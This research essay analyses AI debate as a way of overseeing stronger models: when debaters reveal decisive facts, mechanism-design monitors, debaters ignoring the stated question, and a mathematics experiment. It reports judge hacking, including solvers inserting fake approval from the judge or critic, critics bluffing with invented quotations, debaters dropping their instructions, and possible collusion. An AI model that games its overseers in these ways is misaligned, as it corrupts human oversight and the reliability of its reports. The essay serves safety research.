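Suppose the log contains full names, only customer numbers, or no customer data, and the defending debater can prove which. Without proof, the judge assumes the worst. A defender with a clean log will therefore prove that it is clean. If the defender stays silent, the log must then hold numbers or names, and since the judge will assume names, a defender whose log holds only numbers will prove that too. Only a defender whose log holds names gains nothing by speaking, and the judge already assumes names. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and it needs only one interested party to bring out all the facts.

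Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between parties who can provide verifiable information brings out everything relevant. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker understands the parties' strategies and is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough. But it can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare.

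The result about opposed interests seems encouraging for AI debate, but it depends on the parties knowing what is being decided. Milgrom and Roberts' summary of their results gives conditions on the decision maker's knowledge and the parties' interests, but it omits this one because a standard game of persuasion assumes it. In such a game, each party knows which facts it can prove and what the decision maker is choosing between, and can work out how the choice will respond to what it reveals or conceals. Without the last two kinds of knowledge, a party cannot tell which facts help it.

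The debaters in the patch case have opposed interests, but they will argue over the log only if they know that the verdict depends on it. Otherwise, a debater who could prove that the log is clean, or that it isn't, has no reason to do so.

Unravelling fails for the same reason. It depends on a defender with a clean log speaking up to avoid the judge's suspicion, and a defender who does not know about the suspicion will not speak up. If the chance of a leak is 0.3, a judge who rejects every patch whose debaters never mention the log will wrongly reject about 70 in every 100, and one who accepts them all will wrongly accept about 30. A judge who correctly keeps the probability at 0.3 avoids overconfidence but knows no more about the log than before the debate. The judge could ask the debaters about the log, but doing so would disclose that the log is at issue.

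### A model in which the debaters know the question

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a mathematical model of debate that shows exactly what the debaters' knowledge contributes. At the start, both debaters see the question and the true state of the world. They choose their answers at the same time and then take turns arguing.

In the simplest version, a *feature debate*, the world is a list of features *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is what value some function *f* of these features takes. Each argument reveals one feature. Kovařík and Carey assume that the debaters do not lie about features, since an opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

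Each debater makes *N* arguments. The judge then computes an estimate *f̂*, the average value of *f* across the worlds that are still possible given the revealed features. If the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater's score is |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|, and the second's is the negative of that. The debater whose answer is closer to *f̂* wins.

If *f* depends on at most *N* features, each debater does best by giving the true answer, because either debater could reveal every relevant feature without the other's help. If *f* depends on *N* + 1 features, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

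Kovařík and Carey illustrate this with a conjunction. The question is whether features 1 to *K* are all equal to 1, when each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they all are, the honest debater has to reveal all *K* to prove it, while its opponent spends its turns on irrelevant features. In a three-round debate with four relevant features, the judge's probability that all are 1 starts at 1/16 and rises to 1/8, 1/4 and finally 1/2 as the honest debater reveals one per round. To get the largest possible error, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value from 0 to 1, so the judge initially assigns probability 0 to any feature being exactly 1. Its estimate that all are 1 then stays at 0 until it has seen every relevant feature.

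Code review often has this form, since a patch may have to meet every requirement on a list. Proving that it does takes an argument for each requirement, but a single argument may be enough to prove that it fails.

Kovařík and Carey suggest extending the model to debaters who see the world imperfectly, but not to debaters who are mistaken about the question. To add that case, let feature 1 be 1 if the patch fixes the bug, and feature 2 be 1 if it keeps customer data private. The debaters think the question is about feature 1, but the judge's verdict depends on feature 2. Neither debater has any reason to reveal feature 2, so unless one of them does so by chance, the judge's probability that it is 1 stays at 1/2, however long the debate lasts. The guarantee for sufficiently long debates therefore depends on the debaters knowing which features are relevant.

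The model also shows how much a judge can learn from what the debaters leave out when they know the question. Kovařík and Carey's judge updates on each revealed feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal, so the honest side of the conjunction needs *K* rounds. A judge who considered the opponent's choices could decide much sooner. The opponent sees every feature, and if a relevant one were 0, it could win at once by revealing it. If it uses its first turn on an irrelevant feature, the judge can infer that the relevant ones are all 1.

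The rule in Barnes and colleagues' protocol is meant to produce this kind of saving, and here the saving is as large as it could be. But the inference is sound only if the opponent knows which features matter. If the opponent believes the question is only about the bug, the judge can infer nothing from its silence about customer data.

### Agents who can see the reward rule

A recent economic model of AI oversight makes a similar assumption about knowledge. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study how to set rewards and permissions for AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. In their example of scalable oversight, a weak monitor steers a stronger AI system, the actor. The human wants the actor's action *a* to match a state of the world *θ*, but the actor prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The monitor can observe the actor's bias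 but not the state. The monitor may also have a bias *w*, so that it prefers *θ* + *w*.

In the version with rewards, the monitor observes *b* and chooses a reward schedule. The actor sees the schedule and the state before acting, so the example assumes that the actor knows the reward rule.

The solution depends on the actor knowing the reward schedule. The actor's own payoff is −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)², and the monitor adds a reward of −2(*b* − *w*)*a*. The total is highest at *a* = *θ* + *w*, which is the action the monitor wants. With *b* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.1, the actor misses the human's target by 0.1. If the actor did not know about the schedule and expected no added reward, the incentive would have no effect, and the actor would choose *θ* + 0.3 and miss by 0.3.

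Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of schedules that gives the human the ideal action even when the monitor is biased. If the monitor picks the wrong schedule, the actor will sometimes find an extreme action more rewarding, which leaves the monitor worse off. This threat deters the monitor from picking the wrong schedule, but it too works only if the actor can see the schedule and respond to it.

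Bergemann and colleagues assume that the actor knows the rule, so their model cannot show how much that knowledge is worth in practice. Their actor also chooses an action rather than arguing before a judge. They regard the mathematics experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues as similar in spirit. But a solver in that experiment could know that its reward was the judge's share of votes without knowing what would win those votes, so knowing the reward formula does not amount to knowing the decisive question.

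### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

A judge can reach a correct verdict without disclosure. The parties may raise the decisive issue by guessing or by covering many issues, and the judge may also be right unaided or by luck.

Disclosure is not sufficient either. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, the question is whether an odd number of features are equal to 1. The debaters know the question and every fact about the world, but if they have one round too few to reveal all the relevant features, the judge's estimate remains at 1/2. Knowing the question can also help a dishonest debater use up its opponent's time. Kovařík and Carey describe features that seem to defeat the honest side's case until that side uses a turn to reveal another feature that resolves the problem. A debater who knows the question can pick out such features.

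Disclosure is therefore helpful but not necessary for a verdict in general, and how much it helps depends on how easy the issue is to guess and how much effort it takes to search. The requirement is stricter when a judge draws an inference from silence. The judge can treat an unchallenged claim as tested only if it has good reason to think that the opponent knew a challenge might win, was able to look for a fault, and had a turn left in which to report it. Disclosure is the most direct way to meet the first condition, but it does nothing for the other two. A judge that cannot tell whether the opponent knew should put the risk of a leak between 0.04 and 0.3, and closer to 0.3 the less likely it is that anybody looked.

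## When the judge answers a different question

In the patch example, the judge cared about customer data before the debate began, and the company failed to tell the debaters. Debaters can also persuade the judge during the debate to decide a question other than the stated one. Joe Collman argues in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* that extremely capable debaters would usually do this.

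### The question-ignoring argument

Collman has in mind a human judge who cares about consequences, debaters who can answer in whatever words they like, and a training process that reinforces the winner's behaviour. His argument goes like this:

1. Picking a winner is an action that affects the world. A judge who cares about consequences will therefore ask which verdict would do the most good, whatever question the designers set.
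2. If little depends on the verdict, the judge may as well follow the instructions. If enough depends on it, the judge will act on the question about consequences instead.
3. With extremely capable debaters, a great deal always depends on it, because they always have immensely valuable information to offer.
4. The most valuable information will rarely have anything to do with the stated question.
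5. So a debater does best by offering that information and arguing that it deserves to win.

Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob instead describes something people could do immediately to make human extinction less likely, and convinces the judge that rewarding him for it is best by the judge's own values. The judge picks Bob despite having no doubt that 2 + 2 is 4.

Bob could have started with "4" and then given his advice, but Collman assumes a limit on the length of an answer, so the arithmetic would have left less room for the advice. The judge is in effect asking which answer of that length would do the most good if selected, and the "4" adds almost nothing.

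Collman is more than 99% confident that the problem arises under optimal play, but only about 70% confident that no trivial fix exists and that designers can't safely ignore it. He expects the problem to develop gradually in training, with answers that first clarify the question, then adjust and extend it, and eventually ignore it. This could start soon after the system becomes better than its users at working out what they should ask next. From then on, designers can no longer steer training by choosing the questions, or protect it by asking only questions on which they expect honest answers to win.

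In this story the debaters know the decisive question and the designers don't. Alice, who took the stated question at face value, loses.

Knowing the decisive question does not guarantee that debaters will contest each other's claims much, either. On every turn, a debater can support what it has already said or add something new that the judge will value. Collman expects new information to be worth more after some point, so the transcript fills with important claims that nobody has examined closely. If Bob's plan has a hidden danger, Alice may gain more by proposing a better plan than by finding the danger.

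### Objections and replies

One commenter points out that the judge can read Bob's advice, act on it, and still vote for "4". Collman replies that the vote also trains the debaters. In his example, somebody asks what time to have lunch while the building is on fire. Alice warns everyone about the fire, and Bob suggests one o'clock. A judge who believes the warning will vote for Alice to encourage such warnings in future.

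This reply works only while the judge thinks the debaters are still learning. Collman accepts that if the debaters' only convincing arguments for ignoring the question were about training, he would expect them to go back to answering it once they knew training had ended.

Another objection is that the advice can wait. The judge could vote for "4" today and ask about extinction tomorrow, with more care. Collman replies that, by his very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars a second permanently out of reach, and each second spent not reducing the risk of extinction loses far more than that in expectation. Many judges would find this estimate unpersuasive. He also argues, without relying on it, that even a cautious judge has better things to reward than "4", such as a suggestion for making the debate protocol safer.

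A judge who cares about consequences might also follow the rules because they see that rewarding irrelevant answers spoils the training. Collman finds this plausible when the irrelevant answer is only slightly more valuable than the direct one. But a debater can reply that training requires direct answers only to important questions, and that this question isn't important. The judge may agree that ignoring the question is generally bad and still make an exception, since people cannot bind themselves in advance. Some exceptions might even be correct, which would make the incorrect ones harder to spot, because ignoring the question is no longer a clear sign that something has gone wrong if a well-behaved system sometimes does it too.

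Collman argues persuasively that telling a judge which question to decide does not ensure that the judge decides it, but his argument is weaker as a prediction. The fire example is convincing because a fire is urgent and easy to confirm, while a plan to prevent extinction is usually neither. A judge who expects debaters to offer such plans has good reason to distrust them. Collman asked readers for ways to test the argument.

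### Remedies

One remedy is to discard every answer that a human judges and show users only answers scored by an AI model of the judge. The content of a human-judged debate then never reaches anybody who could act on it. But the verdict still affects training, and Bob can defend his answer by appealing to that effect alone.

Designers could instead choose what Collman calls Kant 2.0, a judge who follows rules regardless of the consequences. But a skilled debater might persuade this judge to consider them. A judge who ignores consequences might also reward a correct answer that is dangerous to publish, so the designers would need a second judge to filter the answers.

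Collman thinks restricting debaters to yes or no, or to a short list of options, removes the problem in practice, because Bob can no longer submit his advice as an answer. He worries more about the restriction's drawbacks, since many questions have no known list of answers, and sometimes the only safe response is to point out that the question rests on a misunderstanding.

Fixed answers do less for disclosure than this suggests. They restrict what the debaters can submit, but not the judge's reasons for choosing. The judge of the patch can only accept or reject it, and still decides based on data exposure instead of the bug. Fixed answers may even make a change of question harder to notice. Bob's advice is clearly not an answer to "What is 2 + 2?", but a rejection of the patch looks the same whether the judge was thinking about the bug or the log.

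Another participant could argue in every debate that the judge should stick to the rules. The designers would have to train this advocate, probably with a judge who already follows the rules. If its arguments reliably worked, the debaters would anticipate them and answer the question from the start. Collman thinks the advocate might still succeed in, say, 30% of cases, which would catch some departures without preventing them.

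He concludes that reliable answers from highly capable debaters seem to require a non-human judge, though he doesn't know what kind. Current training experiments use models as judges. Even if a model has no view about what is best for the world, it can still reward something other than the correct answer.

### Reward as a form of disclosure

Collman's debaters are capable enough to work out for themselves which question the judge is actually answering, but less capable debaters can learn it from the verdicts. If the judge keeps rewarding arguments about one issue, training will make those arguments more common, even if no prompt mentions the issue and the designers still believe the judge is answering the stated question.

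Suppose the company holds thousands of debates about different patches, and the judge always decides by whether the patch exposes data. Thirty per cent of the patches leak data. The judge notices half of the leaks unaided and all of them when the attacking debater points them out. An attacker who writes only about bugs wins 15% of its debates, and one who finds and reports every leak wins 30%. After about 60 debates of each kind, the difference in win rates would typically be twice its standard error. A long training run could easily detect a difference of that size.

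This kind of disclosure has gaps that a sentence in the prompt would not have. The attacker has to try arguments about data now and then, or it will never learn that they help it win. It can also learn only what recurs. If just one log in a thousand is open to outside contractors, the attacker will learn almost nothing about that case from the verdicts. Nobody tells the designers, so when they see attackers winning more often, they may conclude that the attackers have become better at finding bugs.

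Debaters also learn from the verdicts what the judge actually rewards, including things no designer would choose to disclose. A debater may learn that the judge cares about data exposure, or that the judge believes whoever sounds more certain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar effect in AI-generated research, where optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

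### What the verdicts taught in the mathematics experiment

The mathematics experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 gives the most direct evidence of what debaters learn from a judge. They compared debate with two other ways of training the same starting model. In the baseline, the judge ruled on the solver's solution without hearing a critic. In the other, an automatic checker replaced the judge and rewarded the solver whenever its final answer was right. This gave a rough upper limit for debate and the baseline.

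The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The team trained on half of them and tested on the rest. Working alone, the judge model solved about 67% of the test problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker at these problems for most of the experiment.

To measure how well the verdicts tracked the truth, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

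MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* counts the right answers that the judge accepted, *TN* the wrong answers it rejected, *FP* the wrong answers it accepted, and *FN* the right answers it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The measure is useful for detecting a judge who accepts nearly everything. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts all of these and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. It is correct 80% of the time, but its MCC is only about 0.40.

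Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's errors. This is also called *judge hacking*.

| How the team trained the solver | Peak accuracy on test problems | What happened as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Reward rose while accuracy and MCC fell |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy held up and MCC stayed stable for much longer |
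| Answer checker | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the checker. Its accuracy also lasted as training continued, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop.

The figures need some caution because they pool just three baseline runs and four debate runs, with only one run of the checker. The team gives a probability of 0.9987 that debate has the higher peak, but concedes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower and used only half of each batch to train the solver's solutions. Slower training may therefore explain some of the delay in hacking, though it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

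### Instructions to the judge did not hold

In all versions with a judge, Kenton and colleagues told the judge that its decision "hinges *solely* on the correctness of Alice's *original* solution" (Alice is the solver). They also told it to ignore persuasive language. The instruction to decide the stated question was about as plain as it could be, but it did not work in the baseline. The solver learned to write comments approving its own solution in the voice of the judge or an absent critic. About 90% of solutions had such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's visible evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

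One such solution was to a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Letters 1 to 9 arrive in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task was to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be typed next, so that only the set of letters left from the first seven could vary, and counted 2⁷ = 128 orders. It then added invented remarks from the critic and the judge, such as "Bob can't find flaws". The judge agreed that the answer was 128.

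But letter 9 might have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 is either already typed or has *k* + 1 possible places in the order, which makes *k* + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. A critic could have made this objection in two sentences.

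The critic also largely stopped following its default instructions during training. The team had told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm any correct solution. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. In another run, the team told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution, and it ended up behaving the same way. The team told the judge that the critic had been instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions. That was untrue of the default critic, but training made it a fair description of how the critic behaved.

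The same thing happened when the team told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. With training, it stopped following the instruction and reached roughly the usual peak accuracy. These runs show that when a prompt and the verdicts conflict, training can make the debaters follow the verdicts. They do not test disclosure directly, because none of them hid the decisive question from the debaters.

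What the solver learned about the judge also carried over to new problems. The gap between training and test rewards was smaller when the judge gave the reward than when the answer checker did. When the team trained on a fifth of the data, the difference between these two gaps grew and hacking began sooner. The team suggests that a judge makes similar exploitable errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. If so, reward discloses the judge's fixed habits much better than it discloses what matters in a particular case.

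### Contest, or an appeal to bias?

Where the critic learned that the judge would check real errors, the reward did lead it to challenge the solver. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, and these objections convinced the judge. It also raised invalid objections. In one case it objected to how a correct solution about a geometric sequence handled a possible zero, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

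A judge could reach the right verdict by asking whether the derivation was sound instead of whether the answer was correct. In the debate about the sums of ratios, the judge accepted the critic's objection and then reasoned that one wrong step makes everything derived from it wrong. The answer was wrong, but the judge never found the right one. Applied generally, this reasoning would reject correct answers that have faulty derivations. Kenton and colleagues note that instructing the judge to rule on the final answer makes its work harder, because once it has found a flaw it may have to solve the problem itself.

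In early trials without a word limit, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for long critiques. Its critiques became much longer, and it won almost every debate. The team now thinks that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the debaters. Their limits prevented it but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent study by Wells and others, who trained on easier problems. The solver became more accurate in that study, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

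If the judge's decision secretly depends on data exposure, a debater who learns this from reward can look for evidence that the log is safe, and its opponent can challenge that evidence. If the judge secretly prefers long critiques, there is no claim to test, and the other debater can only complain or write at greater length too. Reward therefore lets debaters argue about the judge's hidden criterion when that criterion is an issue, but if it is a bias, they compete to exploit it.

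A stronger judge is harder to exploit. In another set of runs, the team removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then bluffed routinely, invented quotations from the solution, and claimed the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving the solver a rebuttal made the verdicts more accurate and brought the solver's accuracy nearly up to the level of ordinary debate with the standard judge. But the solver used its rebuttals partly to write in capital letters and accuse the critic, so better verdicts did not mean the arguments had become honest.

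The team also froze the solver and trained the critic with a reward based on the correct verdicts. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to persuade. A debater can therefore know the question and be able to recognise the right answer, but still have trouble learning how to get the judge to accept it.

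### The assumption about human input

In a 2025 sketch of a safety case, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explicitly assumed that the judge is reliable. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and this one concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an isolated datacentre. Its developers train it by debate and continue training it while it works. The argument requires "good human input", meaning that human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge.

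Random mistakes should average out over training, so the assumption is about systematic ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to such errors. UK AISI proposes trial debates to measure them. In mathematics, researchers can check the verdicts against known answers, but the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers, where people may also have biases that nobody knows to look for. The institute expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

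The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments, partly on the expectation that people have fewer systematic biases on technical ones. This does not fully answer Collman, whose example question, "What is 2 + 2?", involves no value judgment. The values in his example come from the judge. UK AISI suggests a check that would help, in which a separately trained version of the agent debates whether a finished research paper is informative about the original question. This makes relevance a separate, explicit question, but the same kind of judge still has to decide it honestly.

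Debaters who know the judge's weaknesses could also help guard against them. In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving assumes that people answer at most a small fraction *ε* of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may use what he has learned about the human judge's mistakes to pick a class of questions and replace the judge's answers with his own, as long as the class covers no more than *ε* of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

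However, the fraction depends on which questions one counts. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters steer half of their disputes into that 1%, the judge will be wrong about half of the disputes. Irving points out that designers can observe which questions the debaters put to the judge, but have to assume how often people get those questions wrong. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could set *ε* by experiment without correct answers to compare with. One suggestion in reply was to raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This sets *ε* by how much caution the developer can accept, and doesn't measure how often people are wrong.

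## How an issue escapes contest while the stated question stays fixed

In Collman's example, Bob wins by getting the judge to decide something other than 2 + 2. But an important claim can also go untested when the debaters know the question and the judge decides only that question. A claim may change meaning whenever someone challenges it, or one debater may set the terms of the argument. Both debaters may rely on the same false premise, or the transcript may influence the judge on something the verdict does not cover. Announcing the question helps with some of these problems more than others, but does not fully prevent any of them.

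### Claims that change meaning under challenge

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem once they made their debaters narrow each dispute to a single claim. The dishonest debater could no longer avoid the claim but could still choose what it meant.

One of their physics debates concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

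A numerical example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose the iceberg weighs as much as 90 litres of water, so it has to push aside 90 litres to float. At first, ice takes up 75 of those litres and air the other 15. When water replaces the air in the cavity, the iceberg sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the surface.

| What "the iceberg" means | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water level rise? |
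|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes, from 75 to 90 litres | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the air inside it | No, it stays at 90 litres | Yes |

The argument needs a meaning with "yes" in both columns, and neither meaning has that. But if the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant the ice and the air. The verdict depends on whether the total displacement increases, but the dishonest debater never has to defend the claim that it does. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which somebody makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

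The honest debater can try to point out the switch by describing both uses of the phrase and explaining why the difference matters, all within 250 characters. Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably. The judge cannot simply rule against anyone who writes ambiguously, because under such a tight limit the honest debater will too. There were also more than two meanings, since "displacement" could include the air that the iceberg pushes aside above the water. The team expected worse trouble with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

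When a claim has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent intends, but this doesn't work when the thing under discussion is too large to describe. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a very long computation, each of whose states is too long for the judge to read. The dishonest debater falsely says that the computation goes from state X through Y to Z, so at least one of the two steps contains an error. But any short description of Y fits an enormous number of exact states. Some of them follow from X and others lead to Z, even if none does both. Whichever step the honest debater challenges, the opponent can choose a state that makes that step correct. The team's solution was to let a debater question isolated copies of its opponent, which cannot tailor their answers to the challenge.

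Announcing the question leaves this route open, since both debaters in the iceberg debate knew what they were arguing about. The announced question may also be ambiguous. Barnes and colleagues thought several physics puzzles looked promising, and noticed only while preparing the dishonest case that the questions were underspecified and that different answers were quite reasonable.

The same could happen in the patch debate, even if the company tells both sides that the verdict depends on whether the patch exposes customer data. The defender could say that the patch exposes nothing, meaning that no data leaves the company's servers, and then argue that it therefore complies with the privacy policy. That follows only if "exposes" also covers letting outside contractors read the log. A longer question stating who must not be able to read which data would prevent this switch. But the company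 can define only the words it thinks of beforehand, and "displacement" came up during the argument.

### Control of the framework

An argument can also consist entirely of true statements and still reach a false conclusion, because it divides up the problem wrongly. An old riddle does this. Three guests pay $30 for a hotel room. The clerk realises that the room costs $25 and sends a porter back with $5. The porter keeps $2 and gives each guest $1. The guests have now paid $27 and the porter has $2, which makes $29, so where is the other dollar?

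The porter's $2 is part of the $27, so their sum means nothing. But every figure is right, and 27 plus 2 is 29, so somebody who checked the statements one at a time would find no mistake.

Barnes and colleagues say dishonest arguments often took this form. If the dishonest debater presented such a case well and the honest debater could only attack it, the debate seemed to go worse than when the honest debater made the positive case. This impression came from informal trials, and the team did not measure the difference.

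A debater can also take over the questioning partway through. In another exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice froze with uneven density. The dishonest debater claimed not to understand what "the density varying" meant, then asked the honest debater a new question.

For the software patch, the defender might say that an invoice export can crash because it runs out of memory, takes too long or encounters a malformed date, and then prove that the patch handles all three. Suppose the proofs are sound, but the export crashes because long-standing customers have invoice numbers in an old format. An attacker that disputes the three proofs will lose. To win, it has to point out that the list is incomplete, and it probably has to find the missing cause too.

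Barnes and colleagues responded by making the debaters' roles symmetrical. The two debaters write at the same time, and each makes a positive case and can object to the other's argument, including its overall structure. The judge therefore sees two ways of approaching the problem. Someone still has to choose which disputed objection the debate will pursue. The team let the dishonest debater choose, to test the rules under unfavourable conditions.

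In the mathematics experiment, the solver writes first and so decides how to set out the problem. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the critic had the clear advantage, at least with their judge, because it could fit its critique to the solution. They see this partly as debate working as intended, since the solver has to write something that will survive whatever objection the critic picks. But the critic can also attack whatever is easiest to make look bad, which may not be the real flaw.

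An issue may escape contest even when the judge asks the questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) analyses a person questioning a single model, which has the structure of consultancy. Because the model's answers can influence what the person asks next, the paper requires a bound in its analysis to hold after every possible history of the dialogue. A check that covered only a list of questions fixed in advance would miss this influence.

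Discussions can also drift from the original problem without anyone steering them. *Stay Focused* (2025) studied groups of language models solving problems through multi-turn discussion, and measured how often they drifted in a way that harmed the result. The rates of drift were 76–89% on generative tasks, where the quality of an answer is more subjective, and 7–21% on high-complexity tasks. Eight human experts examined 170 of the discussions that had drifted. The most common faults were lack of progress (35% of cases), poor feedback (26%) and lack of clarity (25%).

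These models were not competing before a judge, so the rates may be quite different in adversarial oversight. But they drifted from a problem stated at the start, which suggests that stating a question once does not keep a long discussion on it. A correction method the researchers tested mitigated 31% of the cases of drift.

Announcing the question makes it harder for an issue to escape contest this way. If everyone knows the stated question, the honest debater can ask whether handling three causes of a crash amounts to fixing the crash, and the judge can see why that matters. But knowing the question doesn't reveal the fourth cause to the honest debater, and misleading frameworks still worked in the physics debates, where both sides knew the question.

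### Premises that neither side gains by attacking

In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts, and the solver must say what happens to the water level. The level stays the same, because the meltwater weighs as much as the ice did and so fills the space that the ice took up below the surface. Suppose a developer who doesn't know this sets up a debate between "the level rises" and "the level goes down". Both debaters need the judge to believe that the level changes. Either could show that it doesn't, but doing so would refute its own answer as well as its opponent's.

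Suppose the judge privately gives a 40% chance that the level rises, 20% that it falls and 40% that it stays the same. The judge has to choose between the two offered answers, "rises" and "falls", so only the ratio of their probabilities matters, and "rises" is twice as likely. A debater then argues fairly convincingly that the level stays the same, and the judge's probabilities become 20%, 10% and 70%. "Rises" is still twice as likely as "falls", so the best argument in the debate has no effect on who wins.

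Adding the third answer to the judge's options would not be enough, because the debater for "rises" would lose a point by helping the judge find the truth. Under Michael and colleagues' logarithmic scoring rule, its score would fall from log₂ 0.4, about −1.32, to log₂ 0.2, about −2.32.

Competition exposes a shared premise when the premise helps one side more than the other. If the case for "goes down" depended on a mistaken idea about air bubbles much more than the case for "rises" did, the debater for "rises" would gain by attacking it. The premises most likely to go unchallenged are those that both sides need about equally.

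*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) has a simple model that makes the same point more generally. For a question with two possible answers, the judge starts with some balance of evidence between them, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, and each debater's message adds to or subtracts from it:

final balance = starting balance + contribution of debater A + contribution of debater B.

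If neither debater mentions a premise, the judge's initial assumption about it carries through to the verdict. In this model, each debater benefits from convincing the judge, whether or not the debater is right, so competition does not guarantee a more accurate verdict. This is compatible with experiments in which competition helped.

Rewarding both debaters for reaching the same answer would not solve the problem. The same analysis finds that such a reward tends to filter out informative disagreements. A debater who doubts a shared premise then has a reason to keep quiet about it.

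Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and therefore to accept any claim that both debaters agreed on. It is much easier to look for evidence of a lie than to weigh two long arguments. The researchers knew that both debaters might be dishonest, but argued that the protocol only has to make honesty the best strategy. If an honest debater would beat any dishonest one more than half the time, how the judge treats two liars does not matter for optimal play.

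This defence works only if a debater can honestly argue for one of the answers. The team always gave one debater the correct answer, but a developer with an open question cannot be sure that either debater has it. If the only choices are "rises" and "goes down" and neither is true, nobody can honestly defend either one, and the judge would treat the false premise as settled because both debaters accept it.

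Barnes and colleagues also had not worked out how the assumption would affect training. A judge who rewards only complete honesty might give dishonest debaters no reason to become slightly less dishonest. One commenter thought training would still push debaters toward honesty, because the more blatant liar would usually get caught first. That seems plausible for lies the other side gains by exposing, but neither side gains by exposing a premise they share.

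Two AI systems could also protect a premise on purpose. Kenton and colleagues say that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win, and that systems which are already somewhat misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore start training with models they think are not misaligned enough to do this. In the ice example, each debater is trying as hard as it can to win, and the premise survives without collusion because attacking it would not help.

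Announcing the question leaves this route open, because both debaters already know what the judge has to decide. A participant who gains when both answers fail would help. The critic in the mathematics experiment comes close, because it wins if the judge rejects the solution for any reason, and it does not have to defend a rival answer. A critic facing the single proposal "the level goes down" could show that the level stays the same. It might not know this, but it would have a reason to find out.

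### What the transcript tells the judge beyond the verdict

A judge may reach the correct verdict from entirely honest arguments and still form untested beliefs about another issue. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, while choosing evidence that subtly suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict concerns only safety, so the opponent has no reason to argue about maintenance.

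The *task objective* is their term for what the protocol is supposed to evaluate, such as whether the debater wins. A *latent objective* is any other effect the debater wants the exchange to have. The debater's total payoff is the task objective plus λ times the latent objective, where λ represents how much the debater cares about the latent objective. They study the threat of a debater that pursues the latent objective while keeping its expected performance on the task above an acceptable level. The debater can do this without breaking a rule or causing a wrong verdict.

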